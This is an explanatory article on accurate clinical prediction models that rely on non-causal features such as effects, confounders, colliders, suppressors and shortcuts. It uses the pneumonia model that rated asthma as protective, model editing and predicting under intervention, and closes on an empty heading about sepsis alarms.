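# Accurate prediction models whose features do not cause the outcome, and what this means for judging them by plausibility

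## How a model can predict well from features that do not cause the outcome

A prediction model is a rule, fitted to past data, that estimates an outcome or risk from the features of a case. The case may be a patient, a driver, a loan applicant or a photograph. Its features are whatever someone has recorded about it, such as age, a blood test, a credit score or the brightness of each pixel. Some models are short formulas with one weight per feature, and others are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. An algorithm fits both kinds by adjusting the rule until its estimates come as close as possible to the past outcomes.

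That procedure does not require any feature to cause the outcome, so accurate models often draw on consequences of the outcome or traces of how the data were collected. Sometimes a feature even has the wrong sign, so that something harmful appears protective. Such a model can look absurd to someone who knows the subject. People who build and use models in medicine, insurance and psychological testing disagree about how much this should count against a model that predicts well. The answer depends largely on how the association arose.

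### Measuring accuracy

The two most important properties of a model that outputs risks are how well it ranks cases and how well it is calibrated. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a thousand patients a risk of 20%, about two hundred of them have the outcome. A model can have one property without the other. For example, halving every risk that a good model outputs makes the risks wrong but doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC.

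Developers usually hold back a random part of their data and test the fitted model on it. This measures in-domain accuracy, or accuracy on new cases from the setting used for fitting. External validation is a harder test that uses data from a different place, period or population. These data may differ from the data used for fitting, which statisticians call distribution shift, and the model's accuracy on them (out-of-domain accuracy) may be much lower.

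### Five links between a feature and an outcome

Causal diagrams help to keep the possibilities apart. An arrow from one variable to another means that forcing the first to a different value would change how likely the other is, all else held constant. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, introduce the basic patterns with skin cancer, and the simplest is a chain of causes:

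*sunlight → damaged skin cells → skin cancer*

A model that predicts skin cancer from hours spent in the sun uses a cause to predict its effect. Most people have this kind of model in mind when they ask whether a model uses sensible features.

**Effects.** In *flu → fever*, the outcome causes the feature. A doctor who infers flu from a fever predicts a cause from its effect, which *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls anticausal prediction. The paper's example is a program that reads handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the shape of the ink, and the program infers the intended digit from that shape. The paper concedes that predicting in this direction may seem unnatural, but notes that it is very common in machine learning. It is also common in medical diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms.

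Castro and colleagues applied the distinction between causal and anticausal prediction to medical images. Their test is whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. The same photographs of skin lesions may be used in both kinds of task. Predicting a biopsy result from a photograph is anticausal, because the cancer produced both the look of the lesion and the laboratory finding, and retouching the photograph would not change the result. If the label is instead a doctor's verdict by eye (benign, suspicious or malignant), the task is causal, because the verdict is based on the image and retouching could well change it. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, since the radiologist may have read the patient's blood tests as well as the scan.

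**Common causes.** Sunlight also raises vitamin D:

*vitamin D ← sunlight → damaged skin cells*

In this diagram, sunlight is a confounder, a common cause that makes vitamin D and skin damage correlate although neither causes the other. Vitamin D would therefore help to predict skin damage, but taking vitamin D supplements would not affect the skin. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point with storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth rates. Storks may help to predict births, but a government could not raise the birth rate by breeding them. Advising the government requires a prediction under intervention, an estimate of the outcome if somebody took a stated action. A model fitted to records of what happened under ordinary conditions does not automatically provide one. The association in the records can even have the opposite sign to the effect of the action, which is a reversed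 association. For example, asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients because hospitals treated those who had it more intensively.

**Selection.** Two arrows can also meet:

*sunlight → damaged skin cells ← genetic predisposition*

Sun exposure and genes may be unrelated in the population. Among people with damaged skin they are related, because a patient who has avoided the sun is more likely to have the predisposition. This is collider bias, an association that arises when cases are selected on a variable that both the feature and the outcome affect. The association can be strong. Suppose, as an extreme case, that two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of people, and that a person enters hospital if and only if they have at least one of them. In the population, having disease B does not change the probability of having disease A. In the hospital, every patient without B has A, while only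 10% of the patients with B have A. A model fitted to the hospital's records would treat B as strong evidence against A, and it would predict well for new patients admitted under the same rule.

Selection can also change the association between a confounder and the outcome. In *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020) imagine a disease whose risk and symptoms both vary with race. A hospital in a mostly white city receives most of the severe cases, so the link between race and severity in its records depends partly on biology and partly on which patients are sent there, and the pattern of referrals may differ at another hospital. They then tested classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from accelerometer readings, with age as the confounder. They kept the original association between age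 and the disease in one test set and reversed it in the other. The AUROC fell much less for a method that subtracted the estimated effect of age from both the training and test features than for methods that adjusted only the training data.

A feature that has no association with the outcome can still improve predictions, in which case it is called a **suppressor**. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings. One channel contains the signal of interest mixed with the patient's heartbeat, so that *x*₁ = *s* + *d*. A second channel contains only the heartbeat, *x*₂ = *d*. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*. The best model therefore gives both channels weights of equal size, although the second contains no signal.

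The channel that looks useless can even receive the larger weight. In another of their examples, the average reading on channel 1 is +1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. The noise has variance 1.02 on channel 1 and 0.15 on channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30, so noise on the two channels tends to go in opposite directions. The optimal weighting adds twice channel 2 to channel 1, which leaves the gap between the conditions at 3 and cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 1.02 + 4(0.15) − 4(0.30) = 0.42. The correlation with the condition is 0.04 for channel 2 alone, 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.92 for the combination.

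*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a more everyday example. Suppose that a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a reading is more informative once the model adjusts for the patient's age. Age is then a suppressor, because it carries no information about the disease by itself but helps the model remove noise from the blood pressure reading. The causal diagram resembles that of collider bias, since age and the disease (or whatever links the disease to blood pressure) both affect the reading. In collider bias, however, whoever assembled the data selected cases by the common effect, whereas here the common effect is one of the model's inputs.

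### Why a fitted model uses all of them

Models are commonly fitted by minimising an average error, such as the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Among cases with identical features, the prediction that minimises this error is the proportion that had the outcome. The best possible model by this measure therefore gives the frequency of the outcome for each combination of features. Calculating these frequencies does not require knowing whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features.

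Arrows do determine which features can change those frequencies. For any variable in a causal diagram there is a set called its Markov blanket, made up of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once the whole set is known, no other variable in the diagram adds any information. Consider

*smoking → lung disease → cough ← pollen allergy*

The Markov blanket of lung disease is smoking, cough and pollen allergy. Smoking raises the risk of the disease, and a cough is a sign of it. Allergy doesn't help a doctor predict the disease until the patient coughs, when it offers another explanation for the cough. A model restricted to causes would have to predict from smoking alone and ignore the cough, which a doctor would use.

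Real datasets rarely contain the whole Markov blanket, so proxies for the missing variables become useful. If the dataset omits smoking, a model will give weight to stained fingers, because smoking causes both them and the outcome. Inclusion in the dataset is also a variable, fixed at "yes" for every case, so if the outcome affects inclusion, the other causes of inclusion belong to the blanket too.

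Leaving out everything except the main measurement can make a model less reliable when the mix of patients changes, as Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) show in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*. Their example is left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. High body mass index can cause it, and also affects the electrocardiogram that doctors use to detect it. In a simulation with this structure, they fitted one predictor to a biomarker alone and another to the biomarker plus the patient's group, at a site where 40% of patients belonged to one group. They chose the numbers so that a high biomarker meant disease in one group and health in the other. When the first group's share rose above 80%, the biomarker-only predictor did worse than guessing, while the predictor that also used the group matched the best attainable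 performance at every mix. In a second simulation, with milder differences, leaving the group out barely reduced performance. Where the group has only an unstable, non-causal link with the disease, including it can make the model less robust. Whether to include the group therefore depends on the causal diagram, which the modeller has to supply.

### A fever and a scanner tag

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong when a model built at one hospital is used at another. At the first hospital, 10% of patients have a certain infection. Fever occurs in 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others. Of 1,000 patients, 80 have both the infection and a fever, and 90 have a fever without the infection, so a patient with a fever has a 47% (80/170) risk of infection.

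At a second hospital, the same infection has a prevalence of 2%. Of 1,000 patients there, 16 have the infection and a fever, and 98 have a fever without the infection, so a patient with a fever has only a 14% risk of infection. The first hospital's model would still predict 47%. Its AUROC would be 0.85 at both hospitals, because prevalence does not affect how it ranks patients, but it would be poorly calibrated at the second.

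This error is easy to correct. Fever is eight times as common among the infected as among the rest, and that ratio has not changed. Multiplying the odds of infection before anyone takes a temperature (2 to 98) by eight gives 16 to 98, or a probability of 14%. Schölkopf and colleagues describe the correction in general. In anticausal prediction, the mechanism by which the disease produces symptoms can stay the same while the frequency of the disease changes, and Bayes' rule combines the old mechanism with the new frequency. This assumes that mechanisms tend to stay the same when their inputs change, which can be tested. Castro and colleagues call this kind of change prevalence shift. They distinguish it from manifestation shift, in which the disease shows itself differently. This would happen if most patients at the second hospital had taken paracetamol before they arrived, and knowing the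 prevalence would not correct the resulting error.

The first hospital uses a portable machine to X-ray patients who are too ill to walk, and the machine prints a tag in the corner of each image. The tag appears on 60% of infected patients' images and 10% of uninfected patients' images. At 10% prevalence, 60 of every 150 patients with the tag are infected, so the tag implies a 40% risk. At another hospital with the same prevalence, staff use the portable machine equally often for both groups, so the tag implies only the 10% base rate. The tag is six times as common in infected patients as in uninfected patients at the first hospital but equally common in both groups at the second, so adjusting for prevalence cannot restore its predictive value.

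A model that minimises error at the first hospital will use both features. Assume that fever and the tag are independent among the infected and also among the uninfected. Adding the tag to a model that uses only fever then raises the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.915 and lowers the average squared error from 0.062 to 0.049. The table compares the two-feature model's predicted risks with the true risks at the hospital that scans both groups alike.

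| Patient | Model's risk | True risk where the tag carries no information |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and tag | 84% | 47% |
| Fever, no tag | 28% | 47% |
| Tag, no fever | 13% | 2% |
| Neither | 1% | 2% |

The AUROC at the new hospital is 0.85, the same as fever alone would give, so the model's ranking of patients is only modestly worse. Its individual risk estimates have worsened more. If 15% of patients in each group get the portable machine, the average squared error is 0.072, and a model trained without the tag would have done better.

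Fever and the tag are both effects of the infection, so calling them anticausal does not show which one will keep predicting infection at other hospitals. The first hospital's records do not show this either, because any random portion that the developers hold back for testing has the tag on the same 60% and 10% of images. External validation would expose the problem only if the second hospital uses its scanners differently.

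### Shortcuts

Researchers call features like the scanner tag "shortcuts", though their definitions differ. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned the positions.

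A model could have solved the original task using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing it on similar pictures cannot show which rule it uses. People expect it to use shape, and Geirhos and colleagues accordingly contrast shortcuts with the *intended* solution, which works on unusual cases as well as familiar ones. They admit that what counts as intended depends on who is judging. This makes the definition awkward for medicine, where someone may want a model to find things that no expert would have looked for.

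Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels*, describe shortcuts as associations that are easy to represent but unstable. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, define shortcuts by causal paths, without mentioning intention or ease. They sort features into non-shortcuts, shortcuts and irrelevant features. A non-shortcut is connected with the outcome only through paths that hold both where developers fitted the model and where doctors will use it. Their example is the cloudiness of the lungs on a COVID-19 patient's X-ray. A shortcut, such as a hospital's watermark when some hospitals see more COVID-19 than others, has at least one path that does not carry over. An irrelevant feature, such as the number of ribs, has no open path to the outcome.

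On this account, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the data at hand through a link that need not hold where the model will be used. The feature may be a cause of the outcome, an effect of it, or another effect of a shared cause. Whether it is a shortcut always depends on which settings are considered. The watermark is a good predictor as long as the model stays in the hospitals that supplied the images, and it becomes a shortcut when somebody plans to use the model elsewhere. Bellamy and colleagues conclude that only causal knowledge can separate shortcuts from other predictive features, and they want experts to remove the shortcuts before training, for example by cropping out the watermarks. They also note that X-ray machines from different manufacturers leave signatures that the human eye cannot see and that nobody can crop out.

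Their scheme, which they call informal, does not fit suppressors well. They expect a model with enough data to discard irrelevant features automatically. Yet the best model for the brain recordings gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, even though channel 2 has no association with the condition.

### Face validity

When experts judge whether a model's features make sense, they are assessing its face validity, which is how far a model or test appears, to people who know the subject, to use the right things in the right way. The term comes from psychological testing, and testers have long distrusted the concept. The psychologist Charles Mosier examined it critically in 1947, and Shiken, a newsletter for language testers in Japan, reproduces his warning that it is more dangerous because it is "glib and comforting". Others have treated face validity as a property worth studying. *Face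 Validity Revisited* (1985) proposed a four-facet definition and presented data suggesting that researchers can measure it reliably.

Testers usually hold that a test can have face validity without giving valid results, and the reverse. Popham (1990), in *Face Validity*, defines face validity as the perceived legitimacy of a test for its intended use, and regards it as more a political matter than a technical one. The 1985 edition of the professional standards for testing in the United States did not recognise it as evidence of validity. In one of Popham's examples, an American state asked teachers who wanted promotion for a portfolio of lesson plans, exercises and tests that they had written. Outsiders found this entirely sensible. Then the teachers' union pressed officials to publish the detailed scoring criteria, and every applicant assembled a portfolio to match. The assessment still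 looked as good as before, but its scores had become worthless because nearly everyone got top marks.

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, applied the idea of face validity to prediction models. They call it "a very weak requirement" and compare it with a significance test, in that failing it is grounds for concluding that a measure is invalid, while passing it proves nothing. The testers' view is more lenient towards failure, since Popham holds that a test can support sound conclusions even if it doesn't look as though it does. This difference is central to the dispute about implausible models, because a feature that makes no sense can be enough to reject a model on Coston and colleagues' view, whereas on Popham's one has to look at the other evidence.

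Coston and colleagues also argue that a feature can fail a test of face validity if it has no plausible causal path to the outcome. Their example is the attempt to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The path can be indirect. They accept race, an established risk factor for death from COVID-19, as a feature because a plausible path runs through access to healthcare. In their draft questions for developers, though, they ask for features that are defensible as risk factors or protective factors. Their example is an earlier official finding that a child was neglected, which is surely in large part a marker of a family's troubles and only partly a cause of later ones.

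Whether a feature is plausible is therefore a separate question from whether it causes the outcome. Fever does not cause infection, but no doctor would object to a model that used fever to predict it. In the blood-pressure example, age does not cause the disease either. An expert who knew that age and the disease were unrelated might well object to a model that used age, even though the model should use it.

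The expert's judgement also depends on how the model is presented. Few people can read a neural network directly, so developers often show experts a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues report that many popular attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, assign importance to suppressors. In one of their constructed cases, the best model puts equal weights on two features, but its output is statistically independent of one of them because the weights cancel that feature out exactly. A doctor who saw the weights would conclude that the model relied on that feature. Haufe and colleagues note that a high attribution for race or sex may likewise mean only that the model has removed variation linked to that attribute from some other measurement.

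## The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh built models to help hospitals decide which patients with pneumonia to admit. Many people with mild pneumonia recover safely at home on antibiotics, which is more comfortable and much cheaper than a hospital stay, so the researchers wanted a model that would identify as many low-risk patients as possible. One of the models rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia.

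### The data and the accuracy of each method

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of the patients died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables with a known or suspected link to death from pneumonia, such as age, other diseases, vital signs, blood tests and X-ray findings. None of these variables records the treatment a patient received. The database kept the most abnormal finding from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some values may come from after the decision the models were supposed to inform.

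The researchers fitted each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They reported the percentage of patients predicted to survive who died, rather than the AUROC. When the models labelled about 30% of patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. The death rates for the eight methods were within one percentage point of each other at every level the researchers examined, from 10% to 60% of patients labelled as survivors. They estimated that distinguishing logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability) from the other methods would take at least 27,000 test patients, and over two million in some comparisons.

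One of the eight methods produced readable if–then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) had described it two years earlier. One rule classified patients under 23 as low-risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. The project's doctors wanted about 99% of the patients labelled low-risk to survive, so the researchers set the program to treat a false "low risk" as many times worse than a false "high risk". With a ratio of 30 to 1, the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of those died.

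The AUROCs come from two later papers on different groups of patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the 14,199 inpatients with newer methods. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used 2,287 other patients, some of whom had stayed at home. Its models predicted any "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure.

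| Method | Death, 14,199 inpatients | Dire outcome, 2,287 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Rule learner | – | 0.851 |
| Standard neural network | – | 0.854 |
| Neural network also trained on related outcomes | about 0.86 | 0.863 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | – |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | – |
| Additive model | 0.854 | – |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 | – |

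Caruana and colleagues don't give the neural network's exact score on the inpatients, but they write that it beat logistic regression by about 0.02. The often-quoted gap between 0.86 and 0.77 comes from the smaller dataset and probably exaggerates the network's advantage. On that dataset, logistic regression scored 0.828 when fitted on 1,200 patients but only 0.774 when fitted on 1,601. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the way they selected its variables may have caused the drop.

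### The asthma rule

According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner produced a rule from one of the pneumonia datasets that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper contains this rule, so its discovery is known from an account that a project member gave about twenty years later. The association itself is better supported, because the 2015 additive model reproduced it in the 14,199 inpatients.

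The researchers assumed that the neural network had picked up the same pattern, which they could have corrected by dropping the asthma feature or refitting the network without the asthmatic patients. They worried about what else it had picked up, because nobody could read the network to find out. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, the network might rate them as low-risk, which would suggest treating them at home. The group decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model also treated asthma as lowering risk, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

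Caruana and colleagues attribute the association to treatment. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients were less likely to die than others. In the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. He also reports that when the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule, the doctors thought it probably reflected faster and more intensive care.

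Nobody tested this explanation on the inpatient records, and the 46 variables could not have been used to test it because they include neither treatment nor the delay before a patient sought help. Admission decisions could also explain the low death rate, since everyone in the database was an inpatient. If doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, but admitted others only when they were seriously ill, asthma would look protective even if everyone received identical care. This would be collider bias. The models adjust for many signs of severity, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Under either explanation, the low death rate is not evidence that asthma protects anyone. Which explanation is right affects how risky it would be to treat these patients at home, because patients saved by intensive care would be in more danger there than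 patients whose pneumonia was always mild.

### One curve per feature

The model that Caruana and colleagues fitted in 2015 is a **generalised additive model**. It has a separate curve for each feature. To estimate a patient's risk *p*, it reads one score off each curve and adds the scores to a baseline:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of death. Logistic regression has the same form, except that every *f* is a straight line. In an additive model, the curves can bend and jump to fit the data. Caruana and colleagues built their curves from many small decision trees and added ten terms for pairs of features, which a reader can inspect as heat maps.

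A risk of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. From that baseline, the age score subtracts about 0.27 for patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 for patients aged 86. If a patient's other scores add up to zero, the predicted risk is 7.8% for a patient under 50 and 13.6% for one aged 86.

The model's graph for a yes-or-no feature such as asthma is a step instead of a curve, and the step for asthma went down, meaning that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they had no data on care to check this. Caruana's talk names chest pain and heart disease instead. The rule learner had produced no rules about either, so the researchers of the 1990s had not known about these associations.

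The age curve also looked odd in places. Predicted risk dropped above age 100, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to the small number of patients that old, although they also mention that people who live so long may be genetically unusual. Risk jumped at 67, perhaps because people had retired and their health insurance had changed, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently. The heart-rate curve revealed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the hospitals' records used zero for both normal and missing values.

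Reading the model's curves one at a time can be misleading. One of the 46 variables counts how many of ten chronic conditions a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. Having asthma therefore lowers a patient's score on the asthma curve but also adds one to the count, and the model assigns the lowest risk to a count of zero. The asthma curve alone doesn't show the model's whole association between asthma and death.

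### Editing the curves

Because the scores add up, a person can redraw one curve without changing the rest of the model. Wang, Kale and colleagues built a program for this called GAM Changer, which they describe in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). The user can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, force it to rise steadily or delete its effect. The program recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, shows which other features are common among the affected patients, and keeps a history so the user can undo changes.

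A machine-learning researcher on the team used it on the pneumonia model, after discussing each edit with a physician and two other colleagues. They raised the curve above age 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. This edit affected 28 people in their sample of 5,000, a disproportionate number of them women. It wrongly moved two survivors into the group expected to die, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. They also smoothed the jump at age 86. They set the score for asthma to zero, which gives asthmatic patients an average risk. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

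Deleting the asthma column from the data and refitting the model would not have the same effect, because features that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing, could then take over some of its association with survival. Caruana therefore advises developers to keep variables like asthma in the data and edit the model afterwards.

People who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether to edit a model. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model of loan repayment. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores for low debt anyway, one of them because they thought having no debt should not count against an applicant. Another participant worried that anyone with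 access to a model could add whatever relationship they wanted.

In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) had doctors inspect an entire additive model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care within three days of leaving it. The data covered 15,589 intensive care stays and 169 variables. The doctors judged how plausible each curve was and removed the ones they considered problematic, and the resulting model used 67 features. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure whose chance level is the frequency of the outcome instead of 0.5, was 0.119. This was as good as black-box models achieved, and Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that this degree of human control need not reduce performance. The comparison with black-box models does not isolate how the removals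 affected performance. It also doesn't show that the doctors removed the right curves, because they may have removed useful curves that looked wrong or kept harmful ones that looked fine.

### Dying in hospital and dying at home

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that changing the weight for asthma misses the real problem. The models of the 1990s estimated a patient's chance of surviving with the usual hospital care, but the researchers wanted to know the patient's chance of surviving at home. The estimate for patients with asthma was good for hospital care, and the mistake was using it to predict survival at home.

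Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had stated a similar assumption in 1995. A trial that assigned patients to home or hospital at random would have provided the ideal data, but Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial unethical because it would keep some severely ill people out of hospital.

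The database contains no patients treated at home, so setting the model's score for asthma to zero only replaces an estimate with a guess. The same gap affects features that nobody would think of editing. In an invented example, patients with low blood oxygen have a 12% risk of death in hospital, where they receive extra oxygen, and a 40% risk at home. Everyone else has a 6% risk in hospital and a 7% risk at home. A model fitted to hospital records would correctly associate low oxygen with a higher risk, so a doctor who inspected its curves would approve. It would still understate these patients' risk at home by more than a factor of three. Checking for plausibility caught the asthma problem because care had reversed the direction of the association, but it doesn't reveal cases where care only weakens an association, because the curve still looks right.

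The edit still has some merit. To keep asthmatic patients in hospital, a model only has to rate their risk above the threshold for admission, whatever the exact number. A written instruction to admit everyone with asthma would work just as well. The assumption about low-risk patients may also be good enough for most of them. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. Those clinicians could presumably overrule a low score when they saw that the patient had asthma.

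Caruana's view is closer to this objection than his advice to edit the model suggests. He points out that the unedited model would be right for an insurance company that wanted to set prices and reserve money for future care. The insurer needs to know how many asthmatic patients will survive given the care they get, and raising their predicted risk would make its forecasts worse. Caruana concludes that a learned model is right or wrong only for a particular use. The insurer's forecasts also depend on hospitals continuing to treat asthmatic patients as they did before. If hospitals began to send these patients home, more of them would probably die, and the unedited model would become wrong for the insurer too.

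### Predicting the result of a decision

A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to compare the patient's risk of death in hospital with the risk at home. Both risks are predictions under intervention, which statisticians write as E[*Y*(*a*) | *X*], the expected outcome for a patient with features *X* if the doctor chose action *a*. An ordinary prediction model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome for such patients under whatever care they received.

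*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes the "causal blind spots" that arise when developers use an ordinary model for treatment decisions. The pneumonia models ignored treatment. So does QRISK3, which British doctors use to estimate ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and to decide who should take statins. Some people in its data started taking statins during those ten years. A patient may therefore look low-risk because similar people went on to take the drug, which is a bad reason to withhold it.

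Adding treatment to the model as a feature doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a cardiovascular model from New Zealand, fitted to more than 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes the medication entry to "no", the prediction falls to 8%. Confounding probably explains the drop, since earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model omits, both led doctors to prescribe the medication and raised the risk of disease. Stopping the medication would not lower the woman's risk to 8%.

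The 2005 pneumonia data could easily have led to the same mistake, even though they included patients treated at home. Of the 686 patients in the test set, 280 stayed at home, and 5 of them (1.8%) had a dire outcome. Of the 406 admitted to hospital, 74 (18%) did. A model with place of treatment as a feature could easily make home look safer than hospital, because doctors had sent the healthier patients home. To prevent this, the other features would have to capture everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, including how ill the patient looked.

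Some developers instead fit the model only to people who had the treatment, or only to people who did not. This has the same weakness, because the people in either group differ from those a doctor still has to decide about. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

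Adjusting for more variables can also introduce errors. In a British model of death from COVID-19, fitted to data from over 17 million people, current smoking was associated with a lower risk. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so it compared smokers with non-smokers who had the same respiratory health and left out part of the harm from smoking. Collider bias may have added to the error. Non-smokers with respiratory disease are more likely than smokers with it to have another cause, such as a genetic weakness, which might itself increase the risk of death. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers initially took the association as causal, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

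Testing a prediction under intervention is harder than testing an ordinary one because each patient experiences only one of the options. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) separates whether the predicted risks are accurate, given the assumed treatment effects, from whether those effects are right. To examine the assumed effects, it proposes recalculating the validation outcomes with effects, say, 10% or 20% larger or smaller. Another approach stops counting patients once they leave the treatment plan being studied and gives more weight to similar patients who kept to it. This works only if enough patients keep to the plan. If doctors almost never treated pneumonia patients with asthma at home, their records would contain little evidence about what happens to such patients there.

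### A harmful model that stays accurate

Monitoring a model after deployment may not reveal the harm it causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows mathematically that some models harm a group of patients when doctors act on their predictions, but still distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk patients afterwards.

*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from advanced lung cancer. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. Doctors who see the prediction may withhold radiotherapy because they think these patients won't live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the doctors would be withholding it from the patients it would help most.

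Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. At first everyone receives radiotherapy, and the model correctly predicts a one-year risk of death of 60% for the fast-growing group and 40% for the slow-growing group. Then doctors start to use the model and treat only the slow-growing group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 60 | 80 |
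| Deaths among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 40 | 40 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUROC rises when twenty more people die, because the extra deaths all occur in the group that the model had already rated as high-risk. This makes the model's ranking look better.

Checking calibration does show that something has changed, since the model predicts 60% for a group in which 80% now die. But the hospital might respond by refitting the model to the new data. The new model would predict 80%, which would be perfectly calibrated as long as doctors kept withholding radiotherapy, and would give them even more reason to withhold it. The 2023 paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions. If every predicted risk still matches the observed frequency, using the model has not changed how often the outcome occurs among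 patients given that prediction.

Sending asthmatic patients home would have had the opposite effect, lowering the pneumonia model's AUROC, because more of the patients it rated as low risk would have died. A hospital that monitored the AUROC could have noticed, but only after some of those deaths. The asthma rule also contradicted doctors' view of asthma as a serious risk factor, whereas a model that predicts earlier death from faster-growing tumours has excellent face validity.

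Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model improves care by giving it to randomly chosen groups of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues had suggested a similar trial for pneumonia. If the clinicians with the model treated more people at home and their patients did at least as well, that would support using it. Such a trial measures the average effect of introducing the model. It would not directly test the model's predictions of an individual patient's risk under each treatment option. Testing those requires data from a trial that randomly assigns the treatment itself.

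## Sepsis alarms that learn from doctors' own suspicions

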